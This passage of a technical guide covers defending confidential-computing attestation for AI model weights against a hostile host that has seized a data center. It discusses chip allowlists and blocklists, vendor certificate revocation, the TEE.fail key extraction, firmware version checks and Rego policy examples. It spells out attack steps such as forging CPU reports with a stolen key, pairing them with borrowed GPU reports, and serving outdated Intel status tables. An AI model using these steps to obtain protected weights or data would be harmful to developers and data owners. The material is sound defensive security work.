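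Adding a chip to an allowlist or removing one from a blocklist grants access, so it should need the same four approvals as reopening a site. One person should be able to revoke access by removing a chip from the allowlist or adding it to the blocklist.

Neither list shows where a chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's attestation doesn't cover a machine's physical location. The inventory records only the site where the developer last had reason to believe the chip was, so a friendly server that has been stolen still passes a check against both lists.

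### Why the CPU and GPUs must match

In a GPU server, the CPU and GPU produce separate attestation reports. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the CPU's report covers the guest, and the GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode. None of the fields NVIDIA lists identifies the CPU that the GPU is attached to. The closest is an optional field for connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs to one another.

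Intel's service can check both reports and return one signed result. Intel prefers this to checking the GPU alone, which it says doesn't give complete protection. But the client collects evidence from each chip independently, and Intel's architecture allows the GPU to be in a local or a remote server, so a joint result alone doesn't show that the chips are in the same machine.

The host can mix up GPUs in several ways. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) sets out a threat model for NVIDIA's system in which an attacker can reassign GPUs between guests, detach and reattach them, or physically remove them.

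Suppose the host has extracted the signing key from a CPU. *AMD SEV-SNP* recounts an attack in which researchers used software alone to recover the secret behind the VCEK on AMD's Milan processors, enough to forge reports for any firmware version. A patch has closed the attack's first step, but a host with physical access might get a key through the TEE.fail attack. It could then:

1. Run its own program in ordinary memory, where it can read everything.
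2. Forge a CPU report that describes an approved guest.
3. Forward the broker's nonce to genuine GPUs in another machine and collect their reports.
4. Send both sets of evidence to the verifier, with a public key whose private half the host holds.

Every signature is valid, so a verifier that doesn't compare identities accepts the evidence, and the broker sends the data key to the host's own program. The GPUs that produced the reports may never handle the weights.

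An allowlist of matched sets makes this much harder. The certificate for the stolen signing key identifies the CPU the key came from, and the verifier looks up which GPUs belong with that CPU. The request fails if the CPU isn't enrolled or the borrowed GPUs belong to another server. To succeed, the host would need a key from an enrolled CPU and reports from the GPUs enrolled with that CPU.

The guest should also tie the reports together cryptographically. An AMD report has a 64-byte field, REPORT_DATA, which the guest fills in before the CPU signs, and Intel's has an equivalent. The guest can hash the GPU reports together with its fresh public key and put the hash in that field. The verifier recomputes the hash and rejects the evidence if anyone has since swapped a GPU report.

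The hash shows that the guest selected those GPU reports, but the verifier must still trust that the guest is using the same GPUs. That trust depends on the guest's measured software, including the NVIDIA driver that sets up the encrypted session with each GPU. A forged CPU report can contain a correct hash, so the inventory is a better defense against forgery than the hash.

### The example site with every chip listed

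By hour one, the developer has denied `site-1` and put the site's 8,000 GPUs and 1,000 CPU identities (one per server) on a blocklist. The 9,000 identifiers, at about 50 characters each, fit in half a megabyte. The developer has also enrolled the friendly site's servers on an allowlist, but the effects of the blocklist alone come first.

The 400 idle servers now fail both the site rule and the blocklist. If the host relabels one as `site-2`, it passes the site rule, but the blocklist still stops it. If these are multi-socket Intel servers, the host can reset them and register new CPU identities. The broker still refuses the key, because the eight GPUs in each server match the blocklist.

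The 600 serving machines already have their keys, so the blocklist affects them only if they restart and have to request new ones.

Suppose the host sells an idle server through a dealer, and the friendly site buys it without knowing its history. The server's `site-2` label is now correct and it has the friendly site's credentials, so it passes any test based on location, but the blocklist still blocks it because of its chips. A single resold GPU installed in a friendly server would also lock that server at its next restart. The developer should tell the friendly site which part caused the block and ask where it came from, since the answer may show how the host is disposing of the hardware. The developer should also check new chips against the blocklist before enrolling them, or an administrator could unknowingly add a seized GPU to the allowlist.

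An incomplete inventory is more serious. Suppose one server arrived at the seized site after the developer's last survey, so its CPU and eight GPUs are not on the blocklist. The host labels the server `site-2`, supplies any stolen credentials that the policy requires, and gets a key. The host now has 601 running copies. The allowlist would have refused the server because nobody enrolled it at the friendly site.

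If only one GPU is missing from the blocklist, the host gains little, because the other seven in the server still match. To get past the blocklist, the host needs eight unlisted GPUs and an unlisted CPU in one machine. A host with 8,000 GPUs can probably afford eight more, so the developer should use the allowlist to decide who gets a key, and use the blocklist mainly to catch seized chips that turn up elsewhere.

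## Vendor revocation of a chip's certificate

A developer's blocklist works only at that developer's own key broker, and other companies that check the same chips never see it. The vendor that certified a chip can reach all of them by revoking the chip's certificate, after which any verifier with current revocation data should reject the chip's evidence. A developer can request a revocation, but only the vendor can carry it out. Revocation matters most when a signing key has leaked from a chip, because whoever holds the key can make an unprotected computer look like a genuine TEE.

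### From the vendor's root to one chip

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. No verifier could keep a list of every genuine chip's key, so it stores one root certificate and follows a chain of signatures down to the chip. For an Intel server, Intel specifies three levels:

1. Intel signs the root certificate itself. It expires at the end of 2049.
2. The root signs two intermediate certificates, each valid for about 15 years. The Platform CA (certificate authority) covers servers with more than one CPU socket, and the Processor CA covers single-socket servers.
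3. An intermediate signs the platform certificate, which covers one server at one firmware level and lasts about seven years.

The platform key certifies an attestation key, which signs the attestation reports. Anyone who steals the platform key can therefore create attestation keys that look genuine.

AMD's chain also has three levels, but its root and intermediate certificates each cover one product, such as the Milan or Genoa processors. An NVIDIA GPU presents five certificates, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. NVIDIA (2023) publishes a root and two levels of intermediate certificates for its devices, so the other two are presumably the GPU's permanent device certificate and one for the attestation key, which changes with the firmware.

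### Signed lists and live queries

Intel and AMD publish certificate revocation lists, which are signed files containing the serial numbers of certificates the vendor has revoked. Intel publishes one list for its root and one for each intermediate. Each list includes its issue date and the date of the next update. The verifier downloads the list, checks its signature and dates, and looks for the serial number of the certificate it is verifying.

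AMD publishes a revocation list for each product but probably can't use it to revoke a single chip. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025), every chip certificate has the serial number zero, so an entry for zero would match every chip under the same intermediate. The specification also authorizes the root, rather than the intermediate that issues chip certificates, to sign revocation lists. The list therefore appears to be meant for revoking the intermediate.

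AMD generates chip certificates on request and doesn't store them, so it could bar one chip by refusing to issue new certificates for it. That wouldn't affect copies already in circulation, which stay valid for seven years. AMD also lets customers fetch certificates in advance for firmware it hasn't released yet, so a host planning a seizure could collect them beforehand. For AMD chips, the developer's own blocklist may be the only practical way to refuse one processor.

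NVIDIA answers live queries about a certificate's status using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the verifier sends the certificate's serial number and hashes that identify its issuer. It can add a nonce so nobody can replay an old response. NVIDIA returns a signed response with the certificate's status, the time of the response and how long the response is valid. The service has covered H100 GPUs since July 2023 and NVSwitches since August 2024, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*.

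With a revocation list, a verifier can keep working while the vendor's servers are down, and the vendor doesn't learn which chip the verifier is checking. A live query gives a fresher answer, but the verifier has to reach NVIDIA, or a cache of its answers, before the developer can release a key.

### What the verifier does with the answer

The possible answers are "good", "revoked" and "unknown". NVIDIA's hosted attestation service handles them as follows.

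| Answer | Meaning | What the hosted service does |
|---|---|---|
| Good | NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate | Continues with the other checks |
| Revoked | NVIDIA has withdrawn the certificate | Returns error 5002 and an empty claim |
| Unknown | NVIDIA's OCSP server doesn't recognize the certificate | Returns error 5003 and an empty claim |
| No answer | The query failed | Returns error 5001 and an empty claim |

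A certificate status of "good" doesn't indicate where a GPU is or who controls it, so the 8,000 GPUs at the example site are still "good" after the seizure. NVIDIA recommends that users stop using a GPU whose certificate has been revoked and get a replacement.

An empty claim contains no passing result, so a policy that requires one fails closed and refuses the key. A policy that accepts the evidence when a check can't finish fails open, and a developer can write one by accident. The latest version of NVIDIA's claims reports the OCSP status, whether the nonce matched and whether the response had a valid signature. Suppose `chain` stands for the part of the result that holds these fields. This line in a Rego policy fails open:

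```
not chain["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status"] == "revoked"
```

It passes a GPU whose status is "unknown", and also one with no status at all. These lines fail closed:

```
chain["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status"] == "good"
chain["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-response-valid"] == true
chain["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches"] == true
```

The last line should also rule out cached responses, because a response NVIDIA signed yesterday can't contain a nonce the verifier chose today. A developer that wants to use a cache would have to drop that line and rely on the response's expiry time.

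The sample command in NVIDIA's documentation leaves out the nonce and doesn't verify the response. That is fine for trying out the service, but in production it would let anyone who controlled the network between the verifier and NVIDIA substitute a false "good" response.

Software changes can also break the revocation check. In August 2025, NVIDIA changed how clients authenticate to the OCSP service and warned that the change was not backward-compatible. If an outdated verifier lost its connection this way and was set to accept GPUs it couldn't check, it could go on accepting revoked ones for months.

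NVIDIA's software adds a separate warning to the result when the stated reason for revocation is a hold, which under the general certificate standard is a suspension the issuer can lift. It's unclear from NVIDIA's list of claims whether a GPU on hold still passes overall, so a cautious policy would be to reject any result with the warning.

### One chip or a whole product line

Revoking an intermediate certificate invalidates every chip certificate below it.

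| Certificate revoked | What stops passing |
|---|---|
| One Intel platform certificate | One server at one firmware level |
| Intel's Platform CA | All multi-socket Intel servers |
| AMD's intermediate for Genoa | All Genoa and Siena processors, which share it |
| One NVIDIA device certificate | One GPU |
| An NVIDIA intermediate at the level above devices | All the devices certified under it |

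How many chips NVIDIA would affect by revoking an intermediate certificate depends on how it divides production among its intermediates. For the security chips in its switch trays, NVIDIA gives each factory its own intermediates, which certify the devices made there. If it does the same for GPUs, revoking one could disable part of a factory's output. Seized and friendly sites may well have chips from the same factory, so the revocation could affect both.

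To cover the whole example site one chip at a time, NVIDIA would have to revoke 8,000 device certificates and Intel at least 1,000 platform certificates. Intel's number could be several times higher because a server has a different certificate at each firmware level. The host could change the firmware and present a certificate that Intel had missed.

Revoking an intermediate certificate would be much quicker, but the friendly site's servers would fail at their next restart, along with those of thousands of unrelated customers. A vendor seems very unlikely to do this over one seized building. It would have good reason to if someone stole the intermediate's signing key, because the thief could then certify any number of chips that don't exist.

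### Who decides, and on what grounds

A developer that suspects a key has leaked can report it to the chip's vendor. Intel's product security team invites reports of genuine attestation keys that someone may be using maliciously. NVIDIA's device certificate site has a page for reporting a compromise. On its security page, the company promises to analyze reports and provide "corrective actions", but it does not commit to any particular action.

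Intel's certificate specification, AMD's interface specification and NVIDIA's OCSP documentation explain how to publish or look up a revocation, but they don't list the grounds for one, including whether seizure of a working chip would qualify. NVIDIA keeps its certificate policies separately, and a developer should check them before relying on revocation.

A vendor would have a principled reason to refuse. A device certificate certifies that a key belongs to a genuine chip, which remains true when the chip changes hands. If vendors revoked certificates over ownership, they would have to judge disputes between their customers, including the host that bought the 8,000 GPUs. A false accusation could leave an innocent owner unable to use confidential computing on any of its hardware.

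The certificate standard that Intel and AMD follow would let a vendor revoke a chip's certificate even if no key had leaked, because it includes reason codes for withdrawn privileges and for holds, as well as for stolen keys. A developer with enough bargaining power could ask a vendor to agree in advance to place a hold on the certificates of listed chips if the vendor receives proof of a seizure. A hold would suit a dispute with an uncertain outcome, since the vendor could lift it later. Without such an agreement, the developer should assume that the vendor will act only on evidence that a key has leaked.

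### TEE.fail

On October 28, 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company disclosed an attack that leaked such a key. They recovered the platform key of an Intel server with Intel's best security status, "UpToDate", by observing the encrypted traffic between its processor and memory (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*). With the key, they could sign reports describing any software they liked, on machines with no protection.

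The equipment cost less than $1,000, mostly because the researchers bought it secondhand. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of attack at around $170,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack takes about 15 minutes and that one forged report contained nonsensical measurements but still verified at the highest trust level.

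The weakness comes from Intel's choice of deterministic memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn from the repeats. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel adopted deterministic encryption to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with a microcode update.

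The attack also undermined NVIDIA's protection without breaking a GPU. The researchers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the checks while running their workloads outside any TEE. Revoking the GPU's certificate would have been the wrong response, because the stolen key was Intel's, not the GPU's. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted a signing key that belonged to software inside a guest virtual machine. The paper doesn't report extracting AMD's chip key, so that part of the work gave AMD no reason to revoke a chip certificate.

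Both CPU vendors had already excluded physical attacks of this kind from the threats their products are meant to defend against. Intel wrote in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position, and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Both expect the data center's operator to provide physical security, but in the example the operator is the adversary.

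Intel nevertheless updated its revocation lists to counter the stolen key, which the researchers' bot used to produce fake attestations automatically. It asked everyone who verifies its attestations to fetch a copy issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, twelve days after the disclosure. Verifiers with the new list should reject the bot's attestations.

The researchers had also distributed a sample verification tool with the bot. The tool contained a saved copy of the old list, and Intel warned that forged reports would still pass its check. The same forged report could therefore fail at one company and pass at another, depending on which version of the list each had saved.

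The twelve days may understate how long a vendor would take to respond to a hostile host. The researchers had told Intel about the attack, and their bot openly produced fakes for anyone to examine. A hostile host would use a stolen key secretly, and Intel can't revoke the key until it learns of the leak.

### How long a revoked chip keeps passing

After the vendor acts, the delay depends on how old the verifier's revocation data is allowed to get.

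| Source of delay | Documented limit |
|---|---|
| Intel's revocation lists | Each list gives the date of its next update, but the specification sets no interval |
| An NVIDIA OCSP response | 24 hours in NVIDIA's sample, which concerns a certificate for reference values |
| The cache in NVIDIA's OCSP client | The time the developer chooses or the response's own expiry, whichever is sooner |
| Trust Outpost, NVIDIA's on-site cache | No published interval |

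The rule for the client's cache comes from NVIDIA's *OCSP Client*. Suppose GPU responses also last 24 hours, and NVIDIA revokes a GPU one minute after signing a "good" response for it. A verifier that keeps responses for one hour and queries NVIDIA directly would detect the revocation within an hour. One that keeps responses until they expire would accept the GPU for almost another day. Chaining several caches doesn't extend the limit if each one discards expired responses.

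The key broker can add to the delay. If the verifier accepts the GPU just before the response expires and issues a token that lasts eight hours, like the example in Trustee's protocol specification, the guest could obtain keys for up to 32 hours after the revocation. With a five-minute token, the limit would be 24 hours and five minutes.

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores OCSP responses and firmware reference values on the customer's premises, for sites that have no internet connection or don't want their attestation to depend on one. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of the design for proprietary models, also accepts a local cache in place of NVIDIA's live service. The template lists this cache under network settings, in a row that names the platform operator and the security team.

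Relying on the host to supply revocation responses would be a poor arrangement for a developer that distrusts the host. The host couldn't forge a "good" response, because it lacks NVIDIA's signing key, but it could withhold new responses and keep serving an old one. The developer would then depend on the verifier to enforce the expiry time and have a correct clock. In the example, the verifier is off-site and can ask NVIDIA directly, so the host can't control which response it receives.

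NVIDIA's earlier contract terms (NVIDIA, 2025) required any company that cached its attestation output for a product to refresh it at least every 24 hours or tell users that it was stale. The current terms (NVIDIA, 2026), last modified in September, have dropped this requirement. Companies must now publish how often they cache the data and warn that NVIDIA may update it more frequently.

Both versions of the license require cloud providers to tell users promptly about revocations and do not let them stop users from going to NVIDIA directly. These rules help against a careless provider, but they are unlikely to deter a host that has seized a building. NVIDIA can normally audit compliance no more than once a year.

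### What revocation adds to the developer's own list

In the example, vendor revocation would make little difference to requests for the developer's weights from known chips at the seized site, because the developer has already blocked those chips. The 600 serving machines don't check revocation data while they run, so they would keep running even if Intel and NVIDIA revoked every certificate in the building. A revoked GPU still computes, and the host can use it for any work that doesn't need attestation.

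Revocation helps other users of the site more than it helps the developer. Suppose the host extracts the platform key from one of the idle servers. The developer's broker refuses that CPU identity, but a second AI company that keeps its own models at the site has never seen the developer's blocklist. Its verifier accepts reports forged with the stolen key, and the host receives the second company's weights in readable form. If Intel revokes the certificate, the second company's verifier rejects the reports as soon as it fetches the new list. If a hospital is about to send patient records to what it believes is a protected server, its verifier rejects the reports too.

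A stolen key is more dangerous than a stolen machine because the thief can copy it and use it to authenticate any number of fake machines, in any country, at the same time. The developer's allowlist protects against keys from processors that aren't on it. Chuang and colleagues also recommend such a list, restricted to processors known to be in physically secure places. But if the host took a key from a server that is now at the friendly site, the allowlist would accept the CPU identity, and the host would then need only matching GPU reports. Revocation would prevent this, but it would also lock out the friendly site's server until its owner replaced the key.

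The developer may be the first to see evidence that a chip's key has leaked. If a CPU identity appears in the broker's logs with GPUs that have never been in the same server, or if two machines seem to use one identity at once, someone may have copied the key. The developer should include the certificate and the signed evidence in its report to the vendor, which is more likely to act on a forged signature it can check than on an account of a seizure.

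### Restoring a machine after its key leaks

An honest owner can also end up with a compromised server, because an attacker could extract the platform key (PCK) months before the server is installed, for instance from a secondhand processor, and use it later. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, posted on Intel's forum after the TEE.fail disclosure, Elod raised this problem for TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines. Elod asked which recovery steps Intel supports, how long they take, and when verifiers would start to reject the stolen key. The question still had no reply in November 2025.

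The owner of a multi-socket server can start with a factory reset and register the server's new identity with Intel. The reset doesn't cancel the old certificate, so the thief can keep using the stolen key until Intel revokes the certificate or it expires.

Because Intel can't patch the underlying weakness, anyone with physical access could extract the new key the same way as the old one. The owner should move the server into a secure building before resetting it, and the developer should enroll only the new identity. A hostile host could use the same reset to escape revocation unless Intel barred the CPUs themselves from registering again.

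Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, which would make recovery less dependent on Intel's revocation lists. The data center's operator signs a statement that it controls the server with a particular Platform Instance ID. After a reset, the old endorsement no longer matches the server, so a verifier that requires a current endorsement can reject reports made with the stolen key before Intel revokes anything. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the system is optional and Intel had not yet released the tools for it. The developer would also have to decide whose endorsements to accept, since a hostile host could sign one for every server it has seized.

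A factory reset doesn't replace a stolen key on a single-socket server, because the server's keys come from fuses in the CPU. But Intel's platform key also depends on the firmware version, so installing newer firmware gives the server a different key and certificate. The stolen key is still tied to the old version, so a verifier that no longer accepts that version will reject it.

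## Vendor revocation of a firmware version

When a chip vendor fixes a security flaw in its firmware, it can also declare the older versions untrustworthy. A verifier with current data can then refuse any machine that lacks the fix, even if its chips are genuine and their certificates are valid. The model developer can't start this process, because vendors publish fixes on their own schedule. Revocation also applies only to the firmware version, so a host that has seized a building can get its servers accepted again by installing the update.

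### Security version numbers

A vendor raises a security version number (SVN) only to block older releases, whereas an ordinary version number rises with every release. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by Scott_R_Intel on Intel's forum, describes the SVN as a measure of a component's "security worthiness". When a host loads microcode (low-level code inside the processor), the CPU rejects any version with a lower SVN than the current one, so the host can't load a vulnerable version over a fixed one.

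An Intel server has several components with SVNs of their own, and the full set of numbers makes up its TCB level. Intel signs a status table for each type of processor, and the verifier uses it to rate the server's level. Intel defines these main results:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `UpToDate` | The server has the latest fixes, and no known advisory applies |
| `SWHardeningNeeded` | The firmware is current, but the software inside the guest has to change to avoid a known flaw |
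| `ConfigurationNeeded` | The firmware is current, but the host has to change a hardware setting |
| `OutOfDate` | The server lacks fixes from the latest update |

### An Intel recovery, step by step

Intel calls the process TCB recovery and numbers each round. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists the fixes that each processor needs. On a fifth-generation Xeon server, recovery 20 went like this:

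1. Intel released the fixes. The server needed a new BIOS containing new microcode, and version 1.5.16 of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected guests.
2. On August 12, 2025, Intel disclosed the flaws, published a new status table and began issuing certificates for the new level.
3. The host installed the BIOS and restarted the server.
4. The server registered with Intel again, and Intel issued a new platform certificate.
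5. At the next attestation, a verifier with the new table reported `UpToDate`. It reported `OutOfDate` for a server whose host had skipped the update, and a policy that required `UpToDate` would refuse that server a key.

Some recoveries are easier for the host. Recovery 21, from February 2026, required only a new TDX module on the same processors. The host can install the module while the server is running if the hypervisor supports it. A recovery that affects only this module doesn't require a new registration.

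The host doesn't need the developer's help for any of this. According to Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, an agent on the server can register it automatically at the next start. If the server has no internet connection, the host can carry a file to another computer and register the server from there. The guide mentions no check on who controls the building. If Intel agreed to refuse registration to the seized servers, they would stay at the old level whenever a recovery needed a new BIOS. A developer could try to negotiate this refusal in advance, along with the certificate holds.

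A vendor may release a fix before it updates the status table. According to advisory INTEL-SA-01404, Intel had already released new microcode for some Xeon 6 processors but was still planning the TCB recovery. Until the new table appears, a verifier has no basis for marking unpatched servers `OutOfDate`. Operators can also patch before a flaw is announced publicly. Flashbots, which uses Intel TEEs for blockchain services, reported in *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) that it had fixed two flaws in its affected systems before their disclosure.

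Intel can also make mistakes in the table. Scott_R_Intel reports in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that Intel accidentally required a BIOS update for recovery 19 where a microcode update on the running system should have been enough. Servers with a sufficient fix could therefore fall short of the best status.

### Two valid status tables, a year apart

Intel offers each new table as "early" data from the day of disclosure and as "standard" data 12 months later. Verifiers get the standard table unless they request the early one.

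| Recovery | Early data | Standard data |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
| 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| 21 | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

On this schedule, a verifier using the default in December 2026 still gets the table for recovery 20, so it can rate a server `UpToDate` even if the server lacks the TDX module fixes that Intel disclosed in February.

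Caching can extend the delay by up to 30 days, because Intel requires production systems to cache its collateral, which currently expires 30 days after download. A verifier that downloaded the standard table on August 11, 2026, the day before recovery 20 became standard, could have used it until September 10, going almost 13 months without checking for the August 2025 fixes.

The gap used to be much shorter. Beekman (2025), in *Act now*, writing for the security company Fortanix, says that valid tables were once at most six weeks apart. Intel extended this to six months for the March 2024 recovery and to 12 months for the one in November 2024. The longer gap gives data center operators more time to patch, but it also gives a hostile host an opening if the verifier gets its collateral from a cache that the host runs. The host can:

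1. Leave the vulnerable firmware in place.
2. Request the standard table from Intel, which is older but still valid.
3. Pass the table to the verifier, which finds Intel's signature correct and the expiry date in the future.
4. Download a fresh copy every month until Intel moves the standard data forward.

Fortanix reported the problem to Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began publishing a signed list of evaluation numbers, which verifiers can use to tell tables apart. Each table carries the number of the recovery it belongs to, so a verifier can reject any table below a minimum. Suppose `result` stands for the verifier's output. The policy then needs two conditions:

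```
result.tcb_status == "UpToDate"
result.tcb_eval_dataset_num >= 21
```

If the verifier checked only the first condition, it would accept a good rating from an old table. Checking both requires the host to satisfy the table for recovery 21 or a later one. The developer should get Intel's list directly and raise the minimum after each recovery. Before raising it, the developer should load the new table into its own cache, because otherwise the verifier would refuse every Intel server at both sites.

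In the example, the developer's verifier is off-site and can download the tables itself, so the main risk is that an engineer leaves the default setting in place. Requesting early data fixes that, and checking the minimum number would detect a later change back to the default.

### Grace periods

Even an honest operator can't patch thousands of servers on the day of disclosure. A grace period lets the servers keep receiving keys for a while with an outdated status. Intel's older attestation service applied the same grace period to everybody. Intel says some software vendors wanted a longer one, some a shorter one, and some none. With the current system, each developer can choose its own grace period.

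Intel suggests two approaches. A data center operator can delay loading new collateral into its cache, usually for up to 30 days. A developer that doesn't own the machines can instead write a rule based on the date or evaluation number in the verifier's output. Intel's verification library can also accept expired collateral, but a developer that distrusts the host should not allow this, because the host could then supply the old table indefinitely.

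One of Intel's sample policies accepts an outdated server for seven months after the date of its TCB level. The time this leaves for patching varies. A server at the May 2025 level became outdated on August 12 and would pass until December 13, four months later. A server at the August 2025 level became outdated on February 10, 2026, and would pass only until March 12, 30 days later. A developer could get a fixed period by counting from the new disclosure instead.

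The sample code accepts a server that is either up to date or within the seven months, because Rego treats two rules with the same name as alternatives. A comment in the sample misleadingly describes both conditions as required.

Developers can also refuse servers affected by particular security advisories. But until a fix in late 2025, Intel's library could omit advisories about the TDX module, so a server could pass the advisory check even when a refused advisory applied to it. The bug didn't affect the overall status, so it is safer to check advisories in addition to that status than instead of it.

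A single grace period works poorly for a developer with one hostile host and one friendly one, because a long period gives the hostile host time to exploit a published flaw and a short one can lock out the friendly site. The developer can instead offer the grace period only to chips on the friendly site's allowlist and require `UpToDate` from every other machine.

### AMD leaves the minimum to the developer

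AMD publishes the version numbers that contain a fix, and the developer decides whether to require them. An AMD attestation report contains four TCB versions, each covering the microcode and the firmware of the chip's security processor. Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, explains them as follows:

| Version in the report | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Current | The firmware running now |
| Committed | The oldest version the host can roll back to |
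| Reported | The version the host chooses to present, which may be lower than the committed one |
| Launch | The version in use when the guest started |

AMD lets the host report a lower firmware version so that an update doesn't surprise customers who aren't ready for it. The reported version can never be higher than the committed version, which can never be higher than the current one.

For CVE-2024-56161, a high-severity flaw, AMD gives a minimum SEV-SNP firmware value of 24 on Milan processors and 23 on Genoa (written in hexadecimal as 0x18 and 0x17). A developer has to copy such minimums into its policy for each component and processor type. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* makes this easier by including a column for the value to check during attestation. The delay then depends on how quickly the developer reads the bulletin and how much time the developer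 gives the friendly site to update.

Powell recommends the committed version for deciding whether a machine has the necessary fixes. Requiring the minimum in the reported version too is safer against a hostile host, because the chip derives its signing key from that version. For example, a host that has stolen a Milan signing key for version 23 can write a committed version of 24 into a forged report, but the key's certificate is for version 23. A verifier rejects the forgery if it requires a reported version of at least 24 and checks that version against the certificate. This doesn't help if the host has extracted the chip secret from which the keys are derived.

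The stricter rule can also deny a key to a patched machine. A bug report to Red Hat describes a server that was running version 24 of its SEV-SNP firmware but still reported version 23. The operator of such a machine has to raise the reported version before the machine can get a key.

The launch version matters when the host updates the firmware while a guest is running. The guest may have started on a vulnerable version, and the host may have exploited the flaw before patching it. A cautious policy also requires the launch version to meet the minimum, so the guest has to restart on fixed firmware before it gets another key.

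### How NVIDIA revokes a driver or GPU firmware version

NVIDIA signs a reference integrity manifest for each version of its GPU driver and its VBIOS, the GPU's firmware. The manifest lists the measurements that a GPU running that version should report. According to NVIDIA, the verifier checks the manifest's signature and then compares the measurements in the attestation report with those in the manifest.

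NVIDIA can withdraw a driver or VBIOS version by revoking the certificate behind its manifest. The GPU's measurements still match the manifest, but the verifier no longer accepts it as a reference. The owner doesn't have to replace the GPU, as they would if its device certificate were revoked. NVIDIA tells users to switch to a version it hasn't revoked.

Revoking a certificate affects every firmware version whose manifest it covers. According to an IETF wiki page, the manifest for an NVIDIA ConnectX-7 network card has a 15-year signing certificate issued for the product rather than for one firmware version. Revoking it would invalidate every manifest signed with its key. NVIDIA's advice to switch versions implies that the company can revoke GPU firmware more selectively.

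The host controls the VBIOS, so at a seized site it can install an approved version. But the driver runs inside the guest, whose software has to match the developer's reference values. If NVIDIA revokes the driver version, the host needs a new guest image that the developer has approved. The developer can withhold the image from the seized site, but this offers little protection if the host can get a copy from someone at the friendly site. The developer could also cause the same refusal without NVIDIA by deleting the old image's reference values.

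A VBIOS update can be irreversible. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, the company doesn't support downgrading servers that use its security features from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. The friendly site should therefore try new firmware on a few servers before updating the rest.

### What to do with a certificate on hold

NVIDIA can also put a manifest's certificate on temporary hold, which adds a warning to the attestation result. The compatibility matrix lists manifest status for different driver and VBIOS combinations, and `CERTHOLD` is one possible value.

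According to the usage guide for NVIDIA's local verification tool, the operator of the verifier can set the option `--allow_hold_cert` to make the tool continue when the manifest's certificate is on hold. A key broker that checks only the overall result therefore depends on a command-line setting that somebody may have changed during an outage.

The broker should refuse to release keys while a certificate is on hold. The simplest way is to require an OCSP status of "good" for the driver and VBIOS manifest certificates as well as the GPU's own certificate. This also covers holds, because NVIDIA treats a hold as a reason for revocation. To record why it refused, the broker needs version 3.0 of NVIDIA's claims, which includes the revocation reason. The local tool defaults to version 2.0, which combines the certificate checks into a single true or false value.

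Refusing new keys doesn't interrupt servers that already have theirs, so the developer usually has time to ask NVIDIA about the hold. If the friendly site urgently needs to restart servers, the same four people who can reopen a site could approve an exception. The exception should name the driver or VBIOS version, cover only enrolled chips and expire after a few days.

### Flaws that a new version won't fix

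A vendor can revoke an old version only if it has a better one to offer. In September 2025, academic researchers reported an attack on AMD's TEE that someone with physical access to the motherboard could carry out. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix because the attack is outside the threat model. A developer can require the newest firmware, but that won't prevent this attack. The TEE.fail researchers likewise took their key from an Intel server with the status `UpToDate`.

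Vendors sometimes add protection against physical attacks that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a possible way to run code on the chip's security processor with physical access. In December 2025, AMD released firmware with extra protection for several server processors. An attestation report shows this protection in bit 5 of its platform information, so a developer can require that bit. The developer can't count on vendors to protect against the next physical attack, and a hostile host has unrestricted physical access.

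Intel's support for a processor also ends eventually. Intel says it then stops assessing the product for flaws, and from the next recovery onward the product never gets a positive rating in Intel's newest tables. A host with seized servers can't fix this by updating them. But processors of the same model at the friendly site lose their positive rating too, and support ends far too late to help with a current seizure.

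### The example site before and after an update

Suppose the seized and friendly sites both use fifth-generation Xeon servers with the same firmware. A week after the seizure, Intel publishes a recovery that requires a new BIOS. The developer's verifier loads the new table immediately, and the policy has no grace period. To isolate the effect of the firmware version, suppose also that the developer has not yet denied `site-1` or blocked its chips.

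| Situation | 400 idle servers at the seized site | Friendly servers that restart |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier still uses the old table | Can get keys | Can get keys |
| The verifier uses the new table, and neither site has updated | Refused | Refused |
| Only the seized site has updated | Can get keys | Refused |
| Only the friendly site has updated | Refused | Can get keys |
| Both sites have updated | Can get keys | Can get keys |

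The seized site may well update first. Its 400 servers are idle, so the host can install the BIOS and restart them all in one night. The friendly site has to move customers off each server before restarting it. For a few days, the new rule could lock out servers at the friendly site while the host starts 400 more copies of the model.

The site denial and the chip lists prevent that, so the version rule serves a narrower purpose. If the host gets past the chip lists, it still has to install the firmware fixes to get a key, and it then can't read the weights through the flaws those fixes close. Without the rule, the host could request a key on vulnerable firmware and then attack the guest.

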